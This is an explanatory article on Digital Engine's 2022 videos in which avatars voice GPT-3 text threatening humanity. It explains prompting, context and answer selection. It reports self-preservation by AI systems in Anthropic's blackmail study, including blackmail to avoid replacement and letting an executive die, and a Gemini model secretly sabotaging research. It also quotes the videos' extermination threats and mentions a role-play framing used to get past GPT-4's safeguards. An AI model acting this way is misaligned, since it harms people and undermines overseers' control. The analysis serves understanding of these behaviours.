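# Digital Engine's staged interviews with GPT-3 avatars about AI danger

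## What are the videos, and how did GPT-3 come to speak through a human face?

In 2022, the YouTube channel Digital Engine published several videos in which a lifelike human presenter answers questions as an artificial intelligence. The presenter says that it is conscious and, in later videos, that it is angry with the people who made it. Its words came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its face and voice came from Synthesia, a commercial service that turns typed text into video of a person talking. A narrator also covers AI news, with clips of Elon Musk, the humanoid robot Ameca and Boston Dynamics robots.

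A viewer's comment under Digital Engine's *No, this angry AI isn't fake (see comment), w Elon Musk* (2022) quotes a line that shows the presenter's tone, in which the AI complains that its creators "saw me as nothing more than a tool to be used". The videos also cover other subjects. Video Highlight's *Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90%. w Elon Musk*, a machine-made summary of the July video, lists software that recognises images, sensors that see through walls, a $50,000 factory-built house, tiny robots that might cure disease, and the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions. The summary does not distinguish GPT-3's sentences from the narrator's.

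John Leaver, who lives in the United Kingdom, runs the channel. Chana Messinger's *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him as running Digital Engine and two other channels, Pindex and Inside AI. Messinger works on the video programme of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and describes Leaver as having been helpful to people in the field, so this looks like first-hand knowledge. Libsyn's *Digital Engine*, an advertising page, also names Leaver as the channel's host. A Digital Engine video from November 2025 includes a request for money through Pindex's page on the crowdfunding site Patreon, which gives some further support for the tie to Pindex. Messinger's list is the only evidence that he runs Inside AI.

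### The five videos of 2022

The dates below come from LunarCrush's *Digital Engine* page, which tracks the channel's posts. The other columns are based on what Digital Engine wrote under each video. All five titles also include Musk's name, which the table omits.

| Published | Title | AI system | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2022 | This AI says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree | GPT-3 | Synthesia avatar |
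| 21 July 2022 | Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90% | GPT-3, plus DeepMind's Flamingo | Synthesia avatar |
| 11 September 2022 | This intense AI anger is exactly what experts warned of | GPT-3 | Synthesia avatar and a home-made Tesla robot avatar |
| 6 October 2022 | No, this angry AI isn't fake (see comment) | GPT-3 and LaMDA | Synthesia avatars |
| 22 November 2022 | AI robot terrifies officials, explains our illusion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

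Of the models named in the table, Flamingo was a DeepMind model that could answer questions about pictures, which GPT-3 could not do, and LaMDA was Google's conversational model. Digital Engine says that the October video contains interviews with both GPT-3 and LaMDA, but the chat records it linked as proof cover only GPT-3.

Digital Engine seems to have renamed at least one of the videos after publication. A repost from July 2022 titles the July video *Stunning AI shows how it would remove humans. w Elon Musk* (2022), but lists the same sponsor, tools and sources as *Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90%. w Elon Musk* (2022). LunarCrush also lists the October video under a shorter title, "Angry AI".

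It is unclear whether the November video, *AI robot terrifies officials, explains our illusion, with Elon Musk*, used GPT-3. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that shares technology videos, reposted it on its blog with a description that mentions flying and dancing robots and credits a castle and custom toy guns, but doesn't mention a language model. LunarCrush's copy adds that the AI in the video "obviously isn't dangerous". Digital Engine had used the same phrase in October, then added that GPT-3 isn't conscious. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 supplied lines in November too, so it is safer not to base any conclusions on this video.

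### How GPT-3 produces text

GPT-3's only function is to continue text. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, who interviewed the model, explained that it was trained on Wikipedia, many other websites and books, and that it tries to generate the text likely to follow a given stretch of English. In an example from an OpenAI employee's essay in The Pudding (2021), the model is given "Hello my name" and will usually suggest "is".

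The model takes the text a person supplies, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next one. Repeating these steps produces a paragraph about anger in the same way it produces a recipe.

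Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature favours the most likely words. If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is nearly five times as likely at 0.9 and about seven times as likely at 0.7. Alan D. Thompson's *The GPT-3 Leta video series*, a guide by an AI consultant who had made his own GPT-3 interviews since 2021, gives 0.9 as the default in OpenAI's web interface and recommends 0.7.

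This loop produces a conversation only if someone formats the text as one, and Thompson's instructions show how. The user writes a paragraph saying that what follows is a conversation between a human and an AI, then types a first question with a label for the human's turn. The interface adds a label for the AI's turn, and the model continues with an answer because that is what most likely follows such a label. Another setting stops the model as soon as it produces the label for the human's next turn. Without that setting, GPT-3 would also write the interviewer's next question.

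The model picks each token using only its context, which consists of the opening paragraph, the questions so far and its own earlier answers. The original GPT-3's context was limited to 2,048 tokens, which Thompson estimates at about 1,430 words, or just under three pages. For longer conversations, he advised deleting the oldest exchanges and keeping the opening paragraph. Answers still in the context shape later ones, so if the third answer is angry, the fourth continues a document in which the AI is angry. Between prompts, the model is inactive, or "completely static" in Thompson's words.

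By 2022, the name GPT-3 covered more than one model. OpenAI had trained a newer version, InstructGPT, further to follow instructions, but Thompson preferred the original, davinci, because he found it more creative and less bounded. Digital Engine used only the name "GPT-3" in its descriptions, so we can't tell from them which version produced the speeches about anger.

### From a typed question to a talking face

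Digital Engine discloses its tools and has posted its GPT-3 chat, but its descriptions do not explain how it turned the chat into a talking face. Thompson used the same two products, GPT-3 and Synthesia, and documented each step. His account is a fair guide to Digital Engine's process because Synthesia's design allows few other methods.

Someone first typed a question into a text box, and GPT-3 replied in text. There was no face or sound at this stage.

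Thompson's *Synthesia* describes how he then pasted GPT-3's replies word for word into a text area in Synthesia's online studio. To make an avatar, the company films a real person, often an employee or a hired actor, reading a pep talk of about 265 words on positive thinking in front of a green screen, which takes about five minutes. Software turns the footage into a head that can mouth any text, and a separate synthetic voice, not the person's own, supplies the sound. A reporter for GZERO Media (2024) who had an avatar made of himself called it "a digital puppet" and described his own part as ventriloquism.

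The service then rendered the video, which Thompson says took about ten times the length of the speech, so thirty seconds of talking took around five minutes. Nobody in 2022 could have had a live conversation with one of these avatars. The replies on screen are clips made after the text exchange was over.

Finally, Digital Engine edited the avatar clips together with narration and borrowed footage. According to the sources listed under the July video, some of this footage shows Musk talking to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, talking to another podcaster, Lex Fridman. Neither man is responding to GPT-3, although cutting between faces can easily make it look that way. For the September video, however, Digital Engine says it gave GPT-3 some words from Musk and Ameca to respond to.

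The face, voice and expression therefore carry no information about GPT-3. The model produced text, and a cold stare or hurt tone in the finished video comes from Synthesia's software and whoever picked the avatar. Digital Engine's own remarks support this. Under the October video, it said it had tried to calm viewers by "using a less threatening avatar", so it could have presented the same chat with a more threatening one. In September, according to the description that Lifeboat Foundation reposted, it used a human-like Synthesia avatar alongside a Tesla robot that the channel had built itself. In June, as Lifeboat Foundation's *This AI says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree* records, Digital Engine credited GPT-3 with every answer except a brief joke at the end. An avatar delivers human-written and model-written lines in the same way, because the software receives both as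 typed text.

The robot Ameca, by contrast, had a working live connection to GPT-3 in the same month as the "intense AI anger" video. For a demonstration in September 2022, its maker, the British company Engineered Arts, connected speech recognition to GPT-3 and sent the output to a service that generated a voice and matching lip movements. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Ameca conversation using GPT 3* (2022), the company explains that the robot pauses while this processing takes place. Tangermann's *They Put GPT-3 Into That Robot With Creepily Realistic Facial Expressions* reports the company's claim that nothing in the demonstration was "pre scripted". The company also said that it had given the model a basic prompt describing Ameca, so even in this live exchange, a person had told the model in advance which character to answer as. It is unclear whether the Ameca footage in Digital Engine's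 video came from this demonstration.

### Earlier interviews with the same two tools

The format predates Digital Engine's own interviews. On 3 April 2021, more than a year before its first GPT-3 interview on the list above, the channel published a video about Boston Dynamics robots with a link to an "Interview with the GPT-3 AI" by Eric Elliott, a software developer and author of programming books. A blog post, *What It's Like To be a Computer* (2022), gives the same video address and the full title. Lifeboat Foundation's *What It's Like To be a Computer* reproduces Elliott's description, which credits OpenAI's GPT-3 for the technology and Synthesia for the avatar.

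Thompson's series began five days after that link appeared. He called his AI character Leta, after the psychologist Leta Stetter Hollingworth, and gave it a Synthesia avatar with an Australian accent. Thompson's *Leta transcripts* date the first episode to 8 April 2021, at an online conference on gifted education, where he introduced Leta by saying, "I've never met her; she essentially doesn't exist." He made more than sixty episodes before the series ended in July 2023, when OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its web interface.

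When viewers doubted the October video, Digital Engine sent them to Thompson's channel for "similar AI interviews". Thompson's method is much the same. He held each conversation in text, had Synthesia render the answers, and then filmed himself in a single take, asking the recorded avatar the same questions.

Thompson set Leta's temperament in his opening paragraph, which describes an "uplifting and practical conversation" with an AI that is cheeky, clever and "always friendly, kind, and inspiring". Leta behaved accordingly. For an episode about internet memes he added a sentence making Leta an expert on meme templates, and for a Dungeons & Dragons special he made it an expert player of the game. When he later rebuilt the character on GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, he had to get round the model's safeguards by telling it that he was writing a film script and that it should play Leta.

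Thompson published these paragraphs in full, along with his settings. He volunteered that he re-asked perhaps one question in ten, which he called "a bit of 'cherry picking'". From about the thirty-seventh episode, he ended the videos with a recording of the complete text conversation.

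## How much of what the AI said was prompted or selected?

Digital Engine disclosed less about its method than Thompson did, and its disclosures are spread across descriptions, narration and a pinned comment. The table below collects them. The September narration comes from subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for people learning English.

| Where | What Digital Engine disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|
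| June description | GPT-3 gave all the answers "except the brief joke at the end" | Lifeboat Foundation |
| September description | Similar questions will "usually" get similar answers, with "some variation based on settings and prior conversation" | Lifeboat Foundation |
| September narration | The AIs that wanted to protect, date and end humanity were "all the same AI, just with slightly different prompts" | VoiceTube |
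| October description and pinned comment | "I never change the AI's words"; the GPT-3 chat records include screenshots, a video and a copy of the code | Digital Engine |
| October description | For the September video, the channel gave GPT-3 words from Elon Musk and Ameca to respond to | Digital Engine |

The promise about wording settles whether GPT-3 wrote the sentences that the avatar speaks. There is no good reason to doubt it, since linking the records in public would have been a risky way to lie. But it doesn't settle what text was in the context before each answer, how many answers the channel generated before choosing one, or what it cut, and these matter just as much. Through these choices, a channel could get almost any speech it wanted while being truthful about the wording. Thompson describes the answers in his own series, in the same sentence, as "selected" and, apart from minor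 cleanup, "unedited".

The chat records should show at least what was in the context, but the copy of the October description that survives outside YouTube cuts off the link to them. There also seems to be no transcript of the October video, only the lines viewers quoted in their comments. The September video is much better documented.

### The hostile exchange in the September video

The subtitles don't label the speakers, so we have to infer who is talking from context. The narrator introduces the passage with "Here's where things get out of control" and adds that it is funny but also shows the risk of accidentally sending AI in the wrong direction.

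Next, with no question from the interviewer, a voice announces, "We are the humanoid robots formed from plastic and metal", claims to know its creators' secrets and fears, and promises to overthrow "our human masters". When the interviewer asks if it is joking, it replies that robots are smarter, faster and stronger than people. The interviewer then says it isn't normally this aggressive and asks if something is wrong. It answers that nothing is wrong, but robots are tired of humans treating them like property. Finally, the interviewer asks whether people could nudge it in the right direction. It refuses and vows not to rest "until the human race is extinguished".

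The monologue's opening words suggest that the context accounts for much of what GPT-3 said. GPT-3 had no body, so "plastic and metal" is an odd way for it to begin unless the conversation already included a humanoid robot, which Ameca's words would have provided. Shortly before the monologue, there is a line that seems to be Ameca's, saying that "robots will never take over the world". The monologue contains the opposite promise, so it reads like a reply to Ameca. This is an inference, because the surviving text of the disclosure doesn't specify which words the channel supplied.

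Digital Engine may even have had GPT-3 respond to something GPT-3 wrote earlier. Ameca's assurance may come from an Engineered Arts demonstration in which GPT-3 supplied the robot's answers. Lifeboat Foundation's repost of that demonstration has the subtitle "Will robots take over the world?" The repost dates from four days after the September video, so the demonstration could be the source only if it was older than the video.

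The rest of the video fits the narrator's remark about "slightly different prompts". Right after the vow to extinguish humanity, the subtitles show a calm answer about "my own unique personality", in which the AI says "I" instead of "we". That answer probably came from a different conversation or a different point in the same one. Elsewhere, the interviewer suggests that an AI's affection "could be hiding something else", and the AI agrees that it could use affection to manipulate people. It also agrees to date Musk, and then to date Musk and the actress Emma Watson at the same time.

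The same procedure produced both the AI's threats and its advertisement for the video's sponsor, the online course company Brilliant. The AI recommends the company at the end, saying it has "read a lot of positive things" about it. The narrator concedes that this sounds "a bit too good to be true" and gives viewers a link to check it.

### How one hostile answer leads to the next

Once the monologue is in the context, the model is likely to continue in the same voice. The interviewer's questions can add to the effect. Even a mild remark like "You're not normally this aggressive" adds a description of the speaker as aggressive to the context.

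The exchange is repetitive, as we would expect from this. Both the monologue and the third answer end with "there is nothing you can do to stop us," and both include "rise up" and "take over."

The October answers may have inherited some of this anger. Digital Engine says the first page of its chat records marks the words it supplied for the September video, so the records cover at least part of the September chat. If the October questions continued that chat, the earlier threats could still have been in the context. A viewer quoted the October video as saying "it didn't take much to make me angry", which seems to refer to the September exchange. But GPT-3 could also have said this in reply to a new question that told it it had been angry.

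The "settings" that the September description mentions would include temperature, and a formula shows how much it matters. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Suppose there are only two possible replies, one mild and one hostile, and the hostile one scores 2 lower. Its probability is then

$$p_{\text{hostile}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2/T}}$$

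This comes to about 2% at $T = 0.5$, 12% at $T = 1$ and 21% at $T = 1.5$. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of what the channel did, because Digital Engine's temperature is unknown and GPT-3 draws one token at a time rather than a whole reply.

The same toy example can show the effect of context. At a temperature of 1, the first reply has a 12% chance of being hostile. If the scores swap after a hostile reply, so that another hostile reply scores 2 higher than a mild one, each later reply in a hostile run has an 88% chance of being hostile. The chance of four hostile replies in a row, as in the September exchange, is then about 8%. If the context made no difference and each reply had a 12% chance of being hostile, it would be about 1 in 5,000. So four hostile answers in a row are much weaker evidence of a general tendency than four from separate conversations.

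### Drawing again until the right answer appears

A user who doesn't like a reply can delete it and draw another. If a certain reply has a 5% chance on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in 30 draws is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Fourteen draws are enough to make it more likely than not. This is an illustration, and there is no evidence that Digital Engine drew 30 replies to any question. Unlike Thompson, Digital Engine gave no figure for how often it re-asked questions.

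Selection and context also work together, because a hostile reply that the user keeps makes later hostile replies more likely. In the toy example with a 12% chance, a user would need about eight draws on average to get the first hostile reply, but most of the later ones would come without redrawing. The finished conversation would flow naturally, with every word as GPT-3 wrote it.

Digital Engine's statement that similar questions usually get similar answers is the best evidence against the channel having regenerated answers many times and chosen among them. If the statement holds for the questions behind the September threats, hostile answers were typical and the channel had little need to look for them. But that would make the prompt more important. A viewer who typed one of the interviewer's questions into an empty window would be missing the "prior conversation" that the channel lists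 as a source of variation. The statement also did not include a count of how often the answers were hostile.

### The Guardian's GPT-3 essay

In two well-known cases, people who published an AI's words explained how they had edited them. On 8 September 2020, the Guardian ran an essay by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?*, a blog post, quotes the part of the editor's note below the essay that describes the prompt. The Guardian had asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and had written an introduction in the AI's voice for GPT-3 to continue. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, fed these to the model, which produced eight different essays.

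Mind Matters (2020), a site that covers AI, quotes the rest of the note. The editors picked "the best parts of each" essay, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. They considered this no different from editing a human writer's piece.

The essay drew criticism the same day. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the small print undercut the claim that GPT-3 had written the article "entirely". Mind Matters made what seems the more important point, that the essay's most impressive feature was its coherent narrative, which human editors had put together.

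Later coverage mixed up the human-written and machine-written text. Sky News Australia's *AI attempts to ease fear of robots* (2020) reported that GPT-3 had "failed spectacularly" because it first promised not to harm people and then "abruptly changed tack", writing that it would not be able to avoid destroying humankind. One of the promises Sky attributed to the AI, "I am here to convince you not to worry", comes from the introduction that the Guardian wrote. The abrupt change may also be where the editors joined two of the eight essays, but only the unedited essays could confirm this.

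The AI Incident Database's *Incident 85* describes the essay as including "threats to destroy humankind". The database later downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it no longer met the criteria for inclusion.

Even if GPT-3 wrote every line in Digital Engine's videos, the way the lines were arranged could have changed their meaning. The Guardian at least gave the number of outputs and quoted its prompt, so readers could see roughly how much of the essay was human work.

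### Lemoine's conversation with LaMDA

Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reports that Google engineer Blake Lemoine was assigned to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice. He came to believe it was sentient and published a long interview with it. Brad Pasanek of the University of Virginia dates the post to 11 June 2022, six days after Digital Engine's first GPT-3 interview.

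In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator interviewed LaMDA over several chat sessions and edited these into one. They sometimes changed their own questions for readability, but "never LaMDA's responses". Digital Engine made almost the same promise four months later, and both promises have the same limits.

Lemoine did mark the questions that he and his collaborator had edited, more than a dozen in all. In the one that introduces the subject of sentience, he tells LaMDA he is "generally assuming" that it wants more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if this is true. LaMDA's answer begins "Absolutely." The published question is leading, but readers can't tell whether the original was more or less so. Later, Lemoine tells LaMDA that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person.

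The interview joins separate sessions into what reads as one continuous conversation, and the text doesn't mark where one session ends and the next begins. Readers therefore can't tell which earlier answers were in LaMDA's context at any given point. In an internal version for colleagues at Google, Lemoine and his collaborator wrote that LaMDA expressed its wish for recognition "sometimes prompted and sometimes not", which is hard to check without the separate sessions.

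Lemoine's interview with LaMDA is an obvious candidate for the source of the LaMDA lines in Digital Engine's October video, because it was already public. However, the few lines that viewers quoted don't establish a match. The closest is a complaint that the AI's creators saw it as "nothing more than a tool to be used". In the interview, LaMDA says it does not want to be "an expendable tool". The idea is similar but the wording is different, and the October line may well be GPT-3's. If Digital Engine did use Lemoine's text, its avatar was reading from an interview that someone else had already edited, so the AI's words may have been changed even if Digital Engine kept its promise not to change them.

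### Can anyone still repeat the test?

In October 2022, Digital Engine told doubtful viewers that they could talk to the AI themselves through OpenAI. A fair test would have required copying the full context from the records, including the words from Musk and Ameca, using the same settings, and counting the hostile replies among perhaps a hundred. A single reply would have shown very little. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

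OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its web interface in July 2023, so no one can now do this in the same way. Giving a newer model the same text would only show how that model behaves.

The chat records are therefore the best remaining evidence. Digital Engine seems to have kept posting them, since LunarCrush lists a June 2024 video with its own link to "AI chat records". If the "copy of the code" from 2022 is the request that OpenAI's interface generated for the chat, it should include the model's name, the temperature and the prompt, but not any replies that someone had deleted. The video of the chat might show deleted replies, but only if Digital Engine recorded the chat live rather than scrolling through the finished text.

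## Did the videos present the threats as GPT-3's own views, and were they?

In its video titles, Digital Engine presented the threats as GPT-3's own views. In June 2022 it advertised an AI that "says it's conscious" and added that experts were starting to agree. In July it advertised an AI that "shows how it would kill 90%", and in September it called the AI's anger "exactly what experts warned of". Anyone who read these titles next to a human face could reasonably conclude that a machine had formed views about people and that experts took those views seriously.

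Digital Engine wrote nearly the opposite under the October video, saying that GPT-3 isn't conscious, can't really feel angry, and "obviously isn't dangerous". Someone who read this would conclude that GPT-3 had produced angry text without feeling anger.

Far fewer people had the chance to read the disclaimer. The July description has none, and neither do the surviving copies of the June and September descriptions. LunarCrush credits those three videos with 8 million, 9.6 million and 9.2 million engagements, compared with 3.8 million for the October video. Most of these are probably views, since a copy of the July page shows 8.8 million views.

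People who watched the videos through got some correction, but those who saw only a title and a face in a list of recommendations got none. The September narrator mentioned the "slightly different prompts", and Digital Engine says it stressed in October that the AI can't feel anger. The October title was the best of the four in this respect, because "(see comment)" directed people to the disclaimer. But "isn't fake" is true only of where the words came from, and people could easily take it to mean that the anger was real. The shorter title, "Angry AI", doesn't mention the comment.

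In the pinned comment, Digital Engine offered viewers an interview with OpenAI about "what went wrong" and said it had saved the chat for the company to analyse. So a careful reader could accept that GPT-3 felt nothing and still think the chat had exposed something about the model.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake. They describe the model as playing whatever character the text so far suggests, drawing on the many characters from novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data. A conversation that resembles a love triangle tends to produce a rejected lover, and one about an AI under threat tends to produce a rogue AI like those in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Users can steer the model towards such a role without noticing.

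Shanahan and his co-authors grant that threats coaxed out of a chatbot show what characters the model can produce, but they hold that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the model underneath. People who elicit such threats often feel that they have exposed the chatbot's real nature, but on this account there is no hidden speaker whose opinions the threats could reveal.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. If a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer, it will name something that fits all its replies. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it hadn't settled on one at the start.

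The interviewer could have run the same test on anger by asking GPT-3 what first made it angry and regenerating the answer ten times. If GPT-3 was playing a role, we would expect the grievances to vary, each consistent with the chat. Getting the same grievance every time would fit a lasting grievance inside the model, but it would also fit a strongly drawn character, so only varied answers would be informative. Digital Engine came close to running a version of this test when small changes to the prompt produced one AI that wanted to protect humanity and another that wanted to end it, which makes either wish poor evidence of what the model wants.

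The account fits almost any output, friendly or hostile, so no single transcript could refute it. Shanahan and colleagues also limit it mainly to base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, and say that further training might blur the line between the model and its characters. Digital Engine may have used either a base model or one with further training. Shanahan and colleagues' statement that there is "no-one at home" is an assumption about consciousness, which the 20-questions test doesn't address.

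In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that chatbots' claims to be conscious aren't evidence either way, because training on human writing explains why they make such claims whether or not they feel anything. The chat therefore doesn't support the June title. Digital Engine's later statement that GPT-3 isn't conscious is probably right, but it also needs better evidence than the chat.

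### Stories of AI revolt in the training text

If the rogue AI is a character from the training text, changing that text should change how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, varying only the material about AI. They gave each version 4,174 scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an action its developers would want and a harmful one that would, for example, help it avoid shutdown or gain power.

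They added synthetic documents to the training text for two of the versions. These documents made up about 1% of the text and showed AIs behaving badly or well in situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote no documents for the remaining questions, to see whether any effect would spread to those too.

| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
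|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% doesn't mean that the ordinary model consistently favored harm. The differences between rows matter more. Removing discussion of AI made the model choose harm less often, and adding good examples had a much larger effect.

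The evidence about bad examples is weaker. Adding them raised the rate by six points on the matching questions but did not raise it on the others. After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the version with the extra bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. The filter removed neutral as well as frightening writing about AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of revolt stories.

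Still, the results make it plausible that an AI character's attitudes in a GPT-3 chat came partly from what people had written about AI. This is a problem for the September title, because GPT-3's training text very likely contained experts' warnings and the films that dramatise them. When the model produced a speech matching those warnings, it may have been repeating them, and that would not make them more likely to be true.

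### Can a model report that it is angry?

The presenter also described its own condition as well as making threats. A viewer quoted it as concluding that "there is something wrong with my emotional state". Such a sentence would count as a report only if it depended on something inside the model, not just on the conversation it was continuing.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone can't show whether a model's self-description is real, because an invented one reads just the same. He instead puts a known state into the model and tests whether the model notices it. For example, he records the model's internal activity while it reads text in capital letters, subtracts its activity on ordinary text, and adds the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asks the model whether it detects an injected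 thought. In one such trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the model may have made up the surrounding detail even in successful trials.

For GPT-3, the results on base models matter more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same test on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The base version claimed to detect a thought 42.3% of the time when there was none and about as often when there was one (39.5% to 41.7% at most strengths), so its answers carried no information about its internal state. In another model, OLMo, training on example answers didn't help, and the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The finished Gemma also made things up when asked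 to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, a task similar to an interview with a fictional-sounding AI.

How researchers ask also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when researchers plainly asked the model whether someone had injected a concept, its probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

These models are newer than GPT-3, and an injected concept is not an emotion, so the comparison is indirect. But Lindsey's criteria can be applied to the videos without an experiment. A self-report must be accurate and change when the internal state changes, and the model must not be able to infer it from its own earlier output. Nobody checked GPT-3's internal state, so the accuracy of its claims is unknown. And if the September threats were still in the context in October, GPT-3 could have inferred from the transcript that it had been angry, as any reader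 could.

### Does it matter whether the anger is real?

The best defence of the videos is that if a system produces hostile plans and can act on them, it is dangerous whether or not its anger is real. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that a model playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real damage if it had an email account or access to a bank. GPT-3's unreliable output was also a real fault. OpenAI sold access to the model, and a business that put it in front of customers would have wanted to know that a few lines of context could make it produce a threat to exterminate them.

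Digital Engine later moved towards this argument. LunarCrush lists an October 2024 video with a title saying that AI "doesn't want to kill us it has to". The video's description mentions instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can all give a system reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. In July 2025 the channel cited a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as finding that "all the top AIs will cause harm to avoid being shut down".

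Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes that study, in which researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails given to each model showed that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval. Nobody told it to threaten him, but the researchers had removed the harmless ways of protecting its goal.

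In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never used it with that prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models tested were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

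This supports the defence, because the models took harmful actions in the simulation instead of just talking about them. But Digital Engine's summary was too strong. When the models were threatened with replacement but had no conflict over goals, four of the 16 never resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also acknowledges that it revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, forced a choice between harm and failure, and made the affair so prominent in the emails that a model might use it because that is what would happen in a story. At the time, Anthropic knew of no model behaving this way in real use.

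The results don't fit well with the idea that the models were only playing a role because they recognised a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. This isn't conclusive, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

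Role play may still be part of the explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in its training text, most likely in science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on both documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

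Good stories help, but that doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as writing "We believe" before blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil. Silicon Canals issued a correction in October 2026 after reporting the link to science fiction as proven. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, calling the threats "only role play" explains them but doesn't make them harmless.

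No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of the same research. But Silicon Canals describes a footnote with a rate just under 1% for Sonnet 4.5 and a warning that later models may have read about the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in simulations, including a Gemini model that secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It also cites a real incident in which an autonomous AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

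The general worry behind the videos has held up fairly well. But the September chat provides almost no evidence for it, because GPT-3 could not take actions in that chat and nobody measured how often it would make such threats.

### What would make such a conversation evidence?

Repeated runs with the full original prompt and settings would help test whether the threats reflected GPT-3's own views, provided Digital Engine named the model version and reported every result, including the unremarkable ones.

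The number of runs matters even when every run is hostile. Lynch and his co-authors use a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to show how far a measured rate could be from the true one. If all $n$ runs are hostile, the lower end of the 95% interval is roughly

$$\frac{n}{n + 3.84}$$

For a single hostile conversation, the lower bound is 21%, so the true rate could be anywhere from there to 100%. For 20 hostile runs out of 20, the lower bound is 84%. Even the 21% assumes that nobody picked the conversation because it was striking. If someone did, the formula doesn't apply, and the threats might turn up only once in a thousand attempts. Lynch and colleagues searched for alarming cases in their own work, so they treat their rates as rough and advise against ranking models by them.

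The channel could have tested where the hostility came from by asking the same questions after replacing the words from Musk and Ameca with a conversation about gardening. Suppose GPT-3 threatened humanity in 40 of 100 runs with the original words and 2 of 100 with the gardening conversation. Most of the hostility would then come from the words from Musk and Ameca. If the count was about 40 both times, the hostility would come from the questions or the model itself. Another 100 runs with the AI recast as an overworked human servant could show whether the questions led GPT-3 to write threats for any character or only for those it had learned to write as machines.

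## How did viewers and commentators read the videos?

Millions of people watched the videos without any such test to guide them. A 19 April 2024 copy of the YouTube page for *Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90%. w Elon Musk* shows 8,840,283 views. That is more than nine-tenths of the engagements LunarCrush had counted by February 2026, so most of the video's audience had probably watched it by April 2024.

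The four videos that definitely used GPT-3 have about 30 million engagements in total, though many people probably watched more than one. The channel was already popular. Its July 2021 video about Boston Dynamics robots has 7.4 million engagements and its January 2022 video about Ameca has 5.8 million, so some of the people who saw GPT-3's threats had probably come for robots and Elon Musk.

### What viewers wrote

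A copy of Digital Engine's October page preserves 15 comments from viewers. Five are jokes that treat the AI as a person with a grievance. One viewer told it to get over being treated like property, because humans have had the same treatment. Another welcomed it to the club of those who feel like tools. A third said it sounded like his first wife, who was angry and repeated herself without giving much detail. The jokes respond to the AI's complaint about mistreatment, and none mentions a reason why AI might be dangerous, but they don't show that anyone believed the AI had feelings.

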